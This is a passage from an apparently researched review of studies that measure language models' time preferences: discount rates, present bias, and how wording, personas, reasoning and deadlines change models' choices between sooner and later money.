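Published test questions may be in a model's training data, a problem that human studies seldom face. The Kirby items and formula have been in print since 1999, and the training data may also include typical answers. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, may have the same problem because it takes its discounting questions from a published survey. Discounting is the only task in the set that uses fixed questions instead of generating new ones. Researchers can change the amounts, the delays or the currency, as Goli and Singh did with their tokens. New numbers prevent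 a model from repeating a memorized answer to a particular item, but the format is probably still familiar to any model trained on text about behavioral economics.

Finally, the payments offered to models are imaginary. Andreoni and Sprenger paid each student for one randomly chosen decision, so a careless answer could cost the student money. A model gains and loses nothing by its answer. Estimates from questions about the model's "own" money therefore describe how it answers such questions, and it is unclear what else, if anything, they describe. The problem is smaller when the model is advising a user, because the advice itself is what researchers want to measure and the user may act on it.

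### Checking competence and reliability

A discount rate means little if the model does not understand the question. Before their main experiment, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to recall the format of the task and work out the results of particular decisions. It answered each question correctly in all 25 runs. Ross and colleagues estimated discount rates only for models that valued money less the longer it was delayed and preferred some money to none. Only three of their nine models met both conditions.

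Fish and colleagues argue that the test used by Ross and colleagues is closer to a test of reliability, because a model could discount later money consistently without being able to work out what an interest rate implies. Their competence test gives the model the annual rate the user wants it to apply, then offers amounts just above and below the correct cutoff. At 5 percent, continuously compounded, $100 becomes $105.13 after a year, so the model should refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107. Because this question has a right answer, an unusual preference cannot explain a mistake.

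A model might apply a stated rate perfectly and still choose haphazardly when the prompt gives no rate, so Fish and colleagues report reliability separately from competence. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checks for regularity in another way, by plotting the share of later choices against both the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later payment exceeds the sooner one. The share should rise with the premium and fall with the delay, but for most of the models in that study it did not. Fitting a curve to such answers would still produce a value of k, but that value would not predict the model's next choice.

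## Single money choices: how patient models are and whether they are present-biased

Published estimates of the annual discount rate implied by a language model's answers run from about 4 percent to more than 200 percent. The high estimates come from the 2023 version of GPT-4, and the low ones from models released in 2024 and 2025. Researchers also changed the questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the models. The evidence on present bias is less clear. Some studies report discount curves that predict preference reversals, but in the most detailed one, any extra weight on the present is worth about $1 per $100 in one model and 60 cents or less in the other 15.

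### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Goli and Singh found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 very impatient. The choices included one between 1,000 tokens in one month and 3,000 in thirteen months. Across all 63 items and 22 languages, GPT-3.5 chose the later payment in only 22 percent of runs, and GPT-4 in 16 percent.

GPT-3.5 chose to wait about equally often whether the offered interest was 5 percent a year or 200. To test whether the amounts affected its choices at all, Goli and Singh offered it two amounts on the same date, such as 1,000 or 1,041 tokens in two months. It picked the larger one 74 percent of the time. They concluded that its preferences were lexicographic, meaning that it chose the earlier date and used the amount only to break ties. A chooser who strictly followed that rule would never wait, and would always pick the larger of two amounts on the same date. GPT-3.5 waited 22 percent of the time and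 did not always pick the larger amount, so it followed the rule loosely at best.

GPT-4 chose to wait more often when the interest was higher, so Goli and Singh could estimate its discount rate. They split the languages into two groups and got 95 percent confidence intervals of 172 to 195 percent a year for one and 195 to 221 percent for the other. When they asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before choosing, its share of later choices rose from 16 to 34.5 percent and its choices became more sensitive to the interest. The intervals fell to 121 to 137 percent and 130 to 147 percent.

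The two groups of languages differ in how they mark the future. A German speaker can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while an English speaker normally needs "will" or "going to". Earlier research found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead, and GPT-4 was also a little more patient in those languages.

This is weak evidence for an effect of grammar. The differences between individual languages were far larger than the grammar effect. GPT-4 chose the later reward in 29 percent of runs in Malay and 4.9 percent in Russian. The ranking of the languages also changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and again with written reasoning. GPT translated the prompts, so translation quality may have varied too. Goli and Singh's regressions also count the 63 items in each language as separate observations, although a test of grammar has only 22 languages to compare.

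Ross and colleagues gave nine models from the same period a choice between $1,000 after a delay and a smaller sum now. Six failed the competence check. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models sometimes preferred $0 now to money later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B sometimes valued the $1,000 more after a longer delay than after a shorter one. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design.

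The hyperbolic curve explained 99 percent of the variation in GPT-4's indifference points and 97 percent in GPT-4 Turbo's, but only 57 percent in Gemini's. Ross and colleagues report no exponential fit for comparison, so these results do not show that the discounting was hyperbolic. They also describe the models as much more irrational than rational about time, which is an overstatement for the longest delays, which were up to 50 years. At a market rate of 5 percent a year, $1,000 in 50 years is worth only $87 today, so taking $100 now instead is financially rational.

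### How one model can get opposite verdicts

Suh and Atlas, by contrast, found GPT-4 more patient than the subjects of Richard Thaler's 1981 study. For a three-month wait, GPT-4's implied annual discount rate was 115 percent, compared with 277 percent for Thaler's subjects.

These figures must be converted before they can be compared with the earlier ones, because Thaler's rates are continuously compounded, while Goli and Singh use ordinary yearly rates. A continuous rate of 277 percent doubles the money in three months and multiplies it by 16 over a year, which is an ordinary yearly rate of about 1,500 percent. If Suh and Atlas calculated GPT-4's rate in the same way, its answers imply a required increase of a third over three months, which compounds to about 216 percent a year and falls within the range in the first row below.

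| Comparison | GPT-4's yearly rate | People's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh, tokens, 22 languages | 172 to 221% | Below 100% |
| Goli and Singh, dollars, in English | 119% | 4 to 30% |
| Goli and Singh, kroner, in Danish | 129% | 25 to 28% |
| Suh and Atlas, three-month wait | 216% | 1,500% |

The studies roughly agree on how patient GPT-4 is but differ on how patient people are. Thaler's data alone can make GPT-4 look more or less patient than people. His subjects' answers for $15 imply annual discount rates of 233 percent over one year and 21 percent over ten. GPT-4 looks very patient compared with their three-month answer, about average compared with their one-year answer and extremely impatient compared with their ten-year answer. People also usually discount small amounts more steeply than large ones, and $15 is a small amount. Calling a model "more patient than humans"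 therefore means little without specifying the humans, the delay and the sum.

The format of the answer can also change the result. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between today and a month from now, it earned higher consistency scores than 347 people from a representative American sample who faced the same kind of decisions. But GPT-3.5 had ignored the interest rate when Goli and Singh asked it to choose between two payments.

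Both results can be right, because a chooser who divides the points the same way every time gets a perfect consistency score without considering the terms. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5's scores fell significantly when it had to pick one of 11 divisions instead of naming its own. The scores also fell when the prompt stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the available choices were the same. These drops suggest that GPT-3.5's consistency depended on the particular way the question was asked.

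### Is the discount curve hyperbolic?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that more capable models discount the future hyperbolically. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to estimate the delayed amount that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount was $2,000 at 20 months, for example, the model gave money at 20 months a weight of 0.5. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights and compared the curves' average errors.

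Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fit GPT-4o's discount weights closely, while an exponential curve did not. Across models, higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used as a rough measure of general capability, went with a better hyperbolic fit and a worse exponential fit. Their main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

A simpler explanation than human-like discounting is that the models were adding simple interest. Suppose a model requires an extra $50 for each month it waits for $1,000, without compounding. It is then indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,000 + $50n in n months, so the weight on money in n months is 1/(1 + 0.05n). This is exactly the hyperbolic function, with k = 0.05 a month. For a 60-month wait, the required amount would be $4,000, compared with almost $18,700 if the model compounded 5 percent a month. A model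 that answers with a single letter cannot work out the compound figure in writing.

Delaying both payments would distinguish between the two explanations. A true hyperbolic discounter with the same k, offered $1,000 in 12 months, would wait one more month for an extra $31. A model that adds simple interest from the date of the sooner payment would still require an extra $50. Mazeika and colleagues always offered the $1,000 immediately, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

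They also conclude that hyperbolic discounting means capable models place considerable weight on the future. This is true compared with an exponential curve that starts out equally steep. In the example above, the hyperbolic weight at 60 months is 0.25 and the exponential weight is about 0.05. But a hyperbolic chooser with a large k can still be extremely impatient, so the shape of the curve alone does not determine how much weight the model gives to later money.

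### The amounts models name

Erdem and Ashok estimated β and δ directly from the amounts that seven models named as equivalent to $100 now. Both parameters were higher for the models than for almost all of the 53 countries in the human survey, which means the models were less present-biased (higher β) and more patient (higher δ).

The models' median answers were $105 for a one-year wait and $259 for a ten-year wait, which give δ ≈ 0.90 and β ≈ 1.05. For countries and models pooled, the medians were $200 and $1,000, which give δ ≈ 0.84 and β ≈ 0.60. These pooled estimates mostly describe people, since 53 of the 60 entries are countries. Both sets of estimates are calculated from the published medians, which may combine one model's one-year answer with another's ten-year answer. They are still a better guide than the individual estimates of δ above 1, which do not fit the published answers.

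The $259 figure also suggests that at least one model's typical answer came from a compound-interest calculation, although the prompt said that no calculation was needed. At 10 percent interest, compounded annually, $100 grows to $259 in ten years. A model that applied 10 percent to both questions would answer $110 and $259, and its β would be 1. The β of 1.05 therefore probably reflects a mixture of interest rates, with some models assuming 5 percent or less for the first year, and it would be a mistake to read it as a preference for the future.

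### Sixteen models and four delays

*EconEvals* measures patience much more finely than the other studies. Fish and colleagues asked each model to choose between $100 now and a larger amount later, using 240 larger amounts spread over four delays, and collected 4,800 answers per model.

The table gives the implied annual rate at each delay, the single rate that best fits all four delays, and the reliability score. Fish and colleagues did not estimate β. The next few paragraphs explain the last column, which is a separate calculation based on their four rates.

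| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | All delays | Reliability | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.999 |
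| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 | 1.001 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.994 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.987 |
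| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.994 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.999 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 | 1.001 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.998 |

The overall discount rates lie between 3.8 and 11.4 percent, so the models are very patient compared with people in experiments. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the least patient model overall, would on average give up $100 now for about $112 in a year. Most models were also fairly consistent. Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a reliability score of at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher.

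Fish and colleagues tested whether an irrelevant detail, the user's name, affected the answers of six of the models. Differences between the models explained 97.9 percent of the variation in the one-year rates, and the 36 names they tried had no significant effect overall. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate averaged 13.0 percent for names associated with women and 12.3 percent for names associated with men.

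The implied rates use continuous compounding, so the cutoff amount is X = 100 × e^(rT), where r is the annual rate and T is the delay in years. Converting the rates back into dollars shows how some models may have reached their answers. GPT-5's cutoffs are $100.45, $102.63, $104.81 and $127.76. A savings account paying 5 percent a year would turn $100 into $100.41, $102.47, $105.00 and $127.63. The offers rose in steps of 10 cents at one month, 50 cents at six months and a dollar at the longer delays, and all four of GPT-5's cutoffs are within one step of the savings account. GPT-5 seems to have compared the offers with a 5 percent market rate. Its answers are sensible advice for a user who can earn 5 percent elsewhere, but they are very weak evidence about time preference.

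Round numbers also seem to matter. Four models from three companies (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) have one-month cutoffs between $101.01 and $101.06. They may have treated a gain of less than a dollar as not worth a month's wait. For GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, this is enough to double the implied rate from about 6 percent to about 12, although the difference in money is only about 50 cents.

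### Have newer models become more patient?

GPT-4 with written reasoning discounted at more than 120 percent a year, while GPT-4o, from 2024, discounted at less than 7 percent. The amounts Fish and colleagues offered were too small to detect very high rates at the longer delays, but the models accepted offers well below the maximum, so this limit cannot explain the gap.

Other differences between the studies might explain the different results. Goli and Singh had GPT-4 play a survey participant paid in tokens, while GPT-4o was choosing dollars for a user, and a model may well treat other people's money as an investment problem. This is probably not the full explanation, because Erdem and Ashok asked models about their own preference and the typical answers for a one-year wait were still only $100 to $110. The models themselves have probably changed too, but measuring by how much would require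 asking both generations the same questions.

Where the questions did stay the same, newer models were not always more patient. Among the Claude models in the table, the overall rate fell from 11.4 percent for the oldest to 5.3 for the newest. For OpenAI's models, it fell from 6.7 percent to between 3.8 and 4.9. For Google's, it rose from 5.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

### A charge for waiting at all

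A chooser with no present bias has the same implied rate at every delay. A quasi-hyperbolic chooser with long-run rate ρ is indifferent when 100 = β × e^(−ρT) × X, and rearranging this gives an implied rate of

r = ρ + (−ln β)/T.

The second term is a one-time charge for waiting at all, spread over the length of the wait. A charge of 1.25 percent adds 15 percentage points to the annual rate for a one-month wait, but only a quarter of a point for a five-year wait. This kind of present bias should therefore produce an annual rate that is high at one month, drops quickly as the wait gets longer, and then levels off.

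Gemini 3 Pro fits this description best. Its cutoffs are $102.09 at one month, $106.40 at six months, $112.75 at one year and about $157 at five years. The cutoff rises at 9.9 percent a year between one month and six. At that rate, the one-month cutoff would be $100.83, but it is $1.26 higher. That $1.26 is the charge for waiting at all, and β is 100.83/102.09, or about 0.988. Fitting the formula to all four rates by least squares gives 0.987, the value in the table. Fitting the logarithms of the cutoffs instead, which gives the five-year answer more influence, lowers β to 0.98 and raises the charge to about two dollars.

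By contrast, Claude 4.5 Opus has nearly flat rates of 5.8, 5.2, 5.1 and 5.8 percent, and its fitted charge is about three cents. One 10-cent step in the one-month offers shifts β by about 0.001, so the 11 models with β from 0.999 to 1.001 show no measurable present bias. The other four models have charges of 20 to 60 cents, and for three of them most of the charge comes from the one-dollar threshold at one month.

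The 24.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro is outside the search range of 0 to 20 percent that *EconEvals* gives in both its main text and its appendix. All the overall rates are within that range. Either Fish and colleagues searched a wider range for the separate delays, or the stated range or the figure is wrong. The figure is plausible, since the one-month offers went up to $105, which was enough to detect rates as high as 59 percent.

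A charge for waiting explains Gemini 3 Pro's answers better than hyperbolic discounting does. A hyperbolic curve that matches its rate of 24.8 percent at one month would give 23.6 percent at six months and 22.4 percent at one year, but the actual rates were 12.4 and 12.0 percent. GPT-4o, which Mazeika and colleagues used as their example of a hyperbolic discounter, is an even clearer case. Its rate here halves between one month and six, then stays at about 6 percent up to five years. A hyperbolic discounter's rate always falls as the delay grows, but 12 of the 16 models, including all six Claude models, have a higher rate at five years than at one. Some of these increases are tiny, but they don't support the idea that capable models generally discount hyperbolically. Mazeika and colleagues' result may depend on asking for an immediate one-letter answer.

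Even Gemini 3 Pro's discount on delayed payments may not be present bias. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may account for the cost and trouble of a delayed payment, and they mention hyperbolic discounting as an alternative explanation. In one run out of 20, Gemini 3 Pro turned down $105 in a month. It wrote that cash in hand gives the user flexibility, that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 was too little to justify keeping track of the payment. A fixed cost of $1.26 per delayed payment, or a 1.3 percent chance that the payment never arrives regardless of the delay, would produce nearly the same answers as β = 0.987.

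Larger sums would help to tell a fixed cost apart from present bias or doubt about payment. If the choice were between $1,000 now and a larger amount later, a fixed cost would still be about $1.26, but present bias or doubt would raise the charge to almost $13. Telling the model that the payment is guaranteed and automatic should then remove the doubt and leave any present bias.

If the charge is present bias, models should reverse their choices in only a narrow range of offers. With one month between payments, Gemini 3 Pro would take an immediate $100 but wait when both payments are far away only if the later payment were between $100.83 and $102.09. For the chooser with β = 0.85 in the earlier example, the range was about $101 to $119. This prediction is untested because Fish and colleagues made the $100 immediate in every question. The newest models they tested date from November 2025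 and are now about a year old.

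## Changing the wording, the persona and the reasoning

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that a model's answers reflect a discount rate it already has. Researchers can check this by keeping the sums and dates the same and changing something else, such as the order of the options, the character the model plays, or whether it reasons before answering. If the model has a stable preference, its answers should mostly stay the same. In practice, the answers of the smallest models tested often change. Larger models are more consistent, but not always.

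Wording affects people too, so it would be unreasonable to expect a model's choices to be perfectly stable. In a 1988 experiment by George Loewenstein, people who expected a video recorder in a year would pay $54 on average to get it now, while people who expected it now wanted $126 to wait a year. An irrelevant change matters more when it can override a larger difference in payoff.

### One questionnaire, two very different results

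Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the Kirby questions to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, Alibaba models with about 4 and 8 billion weights. Each model answered as two characters, a 35-year-old with a stable job and a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in treatment, like the patients in Kirby's original study.

Both models looked very patient when they answered with a single word, "now" or "later". With the ordinary adult persona, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025 a day and Qwen3-8B had 0.0016. Claude and Gemini also scored 0.0016, while the human controls in Kirby's study had a k of 0.013. The heroin persona raised k by about 60 percent in both Qwen models, to 0.0041 and 0.0025. In Kirby's study, the patients' k was about twice that of the controls.

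The answers also looked consistent. The best-fitting k matched 85 to 93 percent of each model's answers, compared with 94 to 96 percent for people. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting*, a study of human subjects, excludes anyone below 80 percent, a threshold all the models would meet.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then searched each item for the later amount at which the answer flips. For a chooser with a single k, the flip point on every item gives the same k. If k is 0.0025, someone offered $31 today would wait a week for anything above $31.54, and someone offered $80 today would wait 157 days for anything above $111.40. The models' flip points gave much higher values of k, which varied widely from item to item.

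| Model and persona | k on the questionnaire | Items with a flip, one-word answers | Median k at the flips | Items with a flip, written reasoning | Median k at the flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary adult | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary adult | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
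| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

The means are higher still, from 0.039 to 0.226, because a few items gave extreme values. The highest was 1.249, a rate at which $31 today is worth more than $300 in a week.

Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the questionnaire itself. Kirby's items with a higher k also offer a larger percentage gain. The three items with a k of about 0.001 offer 11 to 14 percent more for waiting, and the three at 0.0025 offer 20 to 23 percent. So a chooser who ignored the delay and waited for any gain of at least 15 percent would answer all 27 items in perfect agreement with a k of 0.0016, the score of Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini. The flip search would reveal this rule, because a 15 percent gain implies a k of 0.021 over 7 days but only 0.0009 over 160 days. The rule can't explain the most extreme flip points, but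 it does show that a low and consistent questionnaire score doesn't prove that a model takes the delay into account.

### Reasoning before the answer

Qwen3-4B became much less willing to wait when it wrote a few sentences of reasoning first. Playing the ordinary adult, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that immediate money is useful for "immediate needs or opportunities". When the later payment was $85, it also mentioned inflation, which would have little effect over seven days. Playing the heroin user, it chose $20 today over $400 in a week and gave no reason.

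Refusals like these count as items without a flip, and the averages are misleading because they leave such items out. With written reasoning, the model became less patient when answering as the ordinary adult, but its mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 because 17 items were excluded. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the change as stronger present bias, but it could equally be plain impatience.

Some responses gave reasons for one option and then chose the other. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and gave a reason, but then answered "later" to an offer of $280 in 19 days. On another item, it argued for $47 today over $924 in 160 days and answered "now". When the later payment was $925, it argued for the $47 again in nearly the same words but answered "later". Random sampling did not cause the switch, because the program always took the most likely word.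 The switch implies a k of 0.117, which is the median for the whole condition in the table, so the published figure depends on an answer that contradicts the reasoning before it.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also see the one-dollar reversal as a sign that the model has no coherent preference. This argument is weaker, because a consistent chooser also switches at some exact amount. The stronger evidence is that the model's reasoning never mentions the extra money and that its switches on different items imply very different values of k.

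*Sparks of Rationality* contains a similar contradiction from Qwen3-8B. Given a choice between $20 and $30 with no delay, the model wrote at length about whether an AI can receive money, concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", and then answered with the $30. Given a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, it calculated that $100 would earn about five cents in a day at a realistic interest rate, so waiting was better. It then raised the lack of a stated rate as a problem, speculated about the purpose of the question, and answered "Indifferent". The model could do the arithmetic but didn't settle on an interpretation of the question.

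The study's main evidence on discounting comes from a formula that it fitted to many choices at once:

log odds of waiting = b₀ + b₁ × delay + b₂ × premium.

b₁ is normally negative and b₂ positive, so a longer wait requires a larger premium. Suppose b₀ is −0.5, b₁ is −0.01 per day and b₂ is 0.05 per percentage point of premium. The model is then indifferent at a premium of 16 percent for a 30-day wait and 46 percent for a 180-day wait. If b₁ were +0.002 instead, the model would be indifferent at about 9 percent for 30 days but only 3 percent for 180, which makes no sense as discounting.

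Qwen3-4B showed this backwards pattern even in thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Qwen3-8B showed the normal pattern with thinking on and off, although the premiums it required differed between the two modes. On other tasks in the study, thinking made models more likely to satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B also chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost exactly by expected value, so its trouble with delays is not a general inability to compare amounts of money.

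Some of the choices could also have tested for present bias. The study offered the same pairs of sums with payment today or in two weeks, in two or four weeks, and in four or six weeks. But the formula uses only the time between the two payments, so it treats all three versions as the same question.

Written reasoning made GPT-4 more patient in Goli and Singh's experiment but made Qwen3-4B less patient in this one. This may be because a stronger model calculates, while a weaker model's reasoning repeats stock phrases about liquidity and opportunity cost.

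### Playing a character

When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing as the heroin user, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, saying that delaying gratification might help it stay focused on recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today. Yet on another item it took $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, and wrote both that it could use the money to buy drugs and that it needed the money to avoid relapse. The real heroin users in Kirby's study were also in treatment, but they were less patient than the controls. The model seems to have drawn on two stereotypes, the recovering patient and the addict, depending on the question.

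These answers also show that a missing flip can mean the model was willing to wait. In this condition the search found no flip on 14 items, but the model had taken the immediate payment on only 5 of the original questions, so on at least 9 of the 14 it had already agreed to wait for the original amount. Either it would have waited for no gain, as with the $54, or it accepted a smaller later payment and refused a larger one. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat all missing flips as extreme present bias, which fits Qwen3-4B's refusals to wait but is wrong for many of Qwen3-8B's missing flips.

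*Sparks of Rationality* tried to change the models' emotions as well as their character. Sadness tends to make people less patient. The researchers told models to act as a sad person, or added a pattern associated with sadness to the model's internal activations. The models did not consistently choose to wait more often as the premium per day rose with either method, so a change in their patience would be hard to interpret. Fear had a clearer effect in one published example, where Qwen3-8B, told to act afraid, took $100 today over $105 tomorrow. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) similarly varies personas in a task that involves actual waiting.

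A prompt can also tell a model directly to be patient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then gave them its eight-row price list. It converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to that. GPT-4o discounted more steeply, not less, when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, whatever the prompt.

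The two models that followed the instruction also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in a disaster scenario. Telling a model that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe made little difference. The paper aims to compare the models with people but reports no figures for people, so it cannot show whether any of these shifts are realistic.

A large shift in this test is evidence that a model follows instructions, but the model could still have a stable preference when it has no instructions. The scatter in GPT-4o's answers is a bigger problem for the idea of a stable preference, since the paper compares that model to a random number generator. But GPT-4o had a reliability score of 0.87 in Fish and colleagues' experiment, where it chose amounts of $100 or more for a user and could write out its reasoning. In the price list, it chose amounts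 of 20 cents or less and could reply only with a row number. The scatter may therefore come more from the task than from the model.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek first said it would start waiting at row 7, where the sooner payment is 14 cents, but in another exchange it chose row 5, where the sooner payment is 16 cents. Row 7 implies an annual rate at least three times as high as row 5 does. DeepSeek said that it had no preferences of its own and had simulated a likely human response. It added that both rows were plausible for a person. Qwen gave a similar explanation for moving from row 5 to row 4. A model's account of its own answer is weak evidence about what produced it, but if the explanation is right, the answers are guesses about how people would respond and need not match exactly.

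The way payments are described also affects models' choices. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models, like people, discount large sums less steeply than small ones and treat gains differently from losses. Their choices also change when the options spell out the zeros, as in "$5 today and $0 in a month". The study suggests a linguistic cause, because large sums are closer to words about delay and the future in the models' internal representations. If so, some apparent patience may be an association between words. The study also found that models discount exponentially, which conflicts with the hyperbolic curves reported by Mazeika and colleagues.

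Goli and Singh found that patience varies with the language of the prompt, and language also affects choices that don't involve money. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas into English and found that eight models' choice probabilities moved by about 20 percentage points on average. The two Claude models it compared most closely stayed in the same relative order. Comparisons between models that answer the same prompts may therefore be more reliable than the absolute rates.

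### Investments with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues' largest behavioral experiment uses questions that sometimes have a right answer. A model chooses between $20,000 in 6 months and either $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in 10 years. The prompt may add a deadline by asking for the option with the "greatest benefit for this time horizon". The researchers used nine deadlines from 1 month to 50 years, plus a version with none. They combined these with the three later amounts, both orders of the options, two label styles and eight descriptions of the situation, and ran the resulting 960 prompts on 30 models.

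With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so the researchers count that choice as coherent. They don't score the other deadlines. Neither payment arrives within one or three months. At six months and ten years, a model could give the expected answer just by picking the option whose date matches the deadline. Beyond ten years, both payments arrive in time, so the choice is again a matter of preference.

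The table gives the share of answers that chose the ten-year payment. The figure in brackets is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer stayed the same when the options changed places.

| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% (98%) | 96% (92%) | 94% (92%) | 88% (92%) |
| 6 months | 14% (73%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
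| 1 year | 55% (23%) | 47% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| 2 years | 82% (65%) | 50% (0%) | 0% (100%) | 1% (98%) |
| 5 years | 92% (83%) | 53% (6%) | 0% (100%) | 3% (94%) |
| 10 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| 50 years | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 97% (98%) | 82% (73%) |

The researchers also studied the internal activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B without a thinking mode. The later model's coherence score was 50 percent, the score a model gets by always picking the first option, and at one to five years it almost always did so. The description of the situation had a moderate effect, while the size of the later payment and the style of the labels had almost none.

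The original Qwen3-4B, with thinking off, scored only 24 percent. Its answers changed smoothly with the deadline, but in the wrong way, as if a longer deadline were a general hint to think long-term. Most of the other open models with about 4 billion weights or fewer also scored below 50 percent.

Several frontier models scored between 95 and 100 percent, including Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models reached these scores without real reasoning. The Claude models almost never chose the later payment when the deadline was under ten years and almost always chose it at ten, which the researchers take as a sign that they applied a simple cutoff.

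The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the later payment always arrives in ten years. A model that checks whether each payment arrives in time therefore gives the same answers as one that follows a ten-year cutoff. A third rule, choosing the payment whose date is closest to the deadline, also gives a perfect score, because five years is slightly closer to six months than to ten years. Changing the date of the later payment would distinguish the three rules. If it came in four years and the deadline were five, only the ten-year cutoff would pick the $20,000. If it came in six years with the same deadline, the closest-date rule would wrongly pick the later payment.

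The researchers also argue that the smaller Claude models start to follow the order of the options when the deadline is 20 or 50 years, where the cutoff no longer helps. But GPT-5.4, which they rate as the closest to rational, also becomes less stable at those deadlines, while Claude Opus 4.7 stays almost as stable as before.

### Choices without a deadline

The prompts without a deadline are closer to an ordinary test of patience. Waiting for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 earns about 18 percent a year, and waiting for $500,000 earns about 40 percent. GPT-5.4 chose to wait for the $100,000 in 62.5 percent of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 81 percent. Both models chose to wait every time for $300,000 and $500,000. A noisy but real preference should produce this pattern.

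Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 also chose the later payment nearly every time, in 94, 100 and 94 percent of answers as the sum went up, so the amount made no clear difference. It could have done this simply by picking the larger number.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option came second. Haiku chose the ten-year payment in 100 percent of answers when it was listed second and in 23 percent when it was listed first. For Sonnet, the figures were 94 and 17 percent. Averaging over both orders gives 62 percent for Haiku and 55 percent for Sonnet, which looks like mild patience or near indifference. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* warns against mistaking this kind of average for a real preference.

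Near-indifference alone probably doesn't explain why order affected these two models' answers. Order changed the answer in at least 77 percent of pairs, and each of the three amounts makes up only a third of the pairs, so order must have changed some answers at every amount. A chooser with one discount rate might be close to indifferent at $100,000, but is unlikely to be close to indifferent at $500,000 as well.

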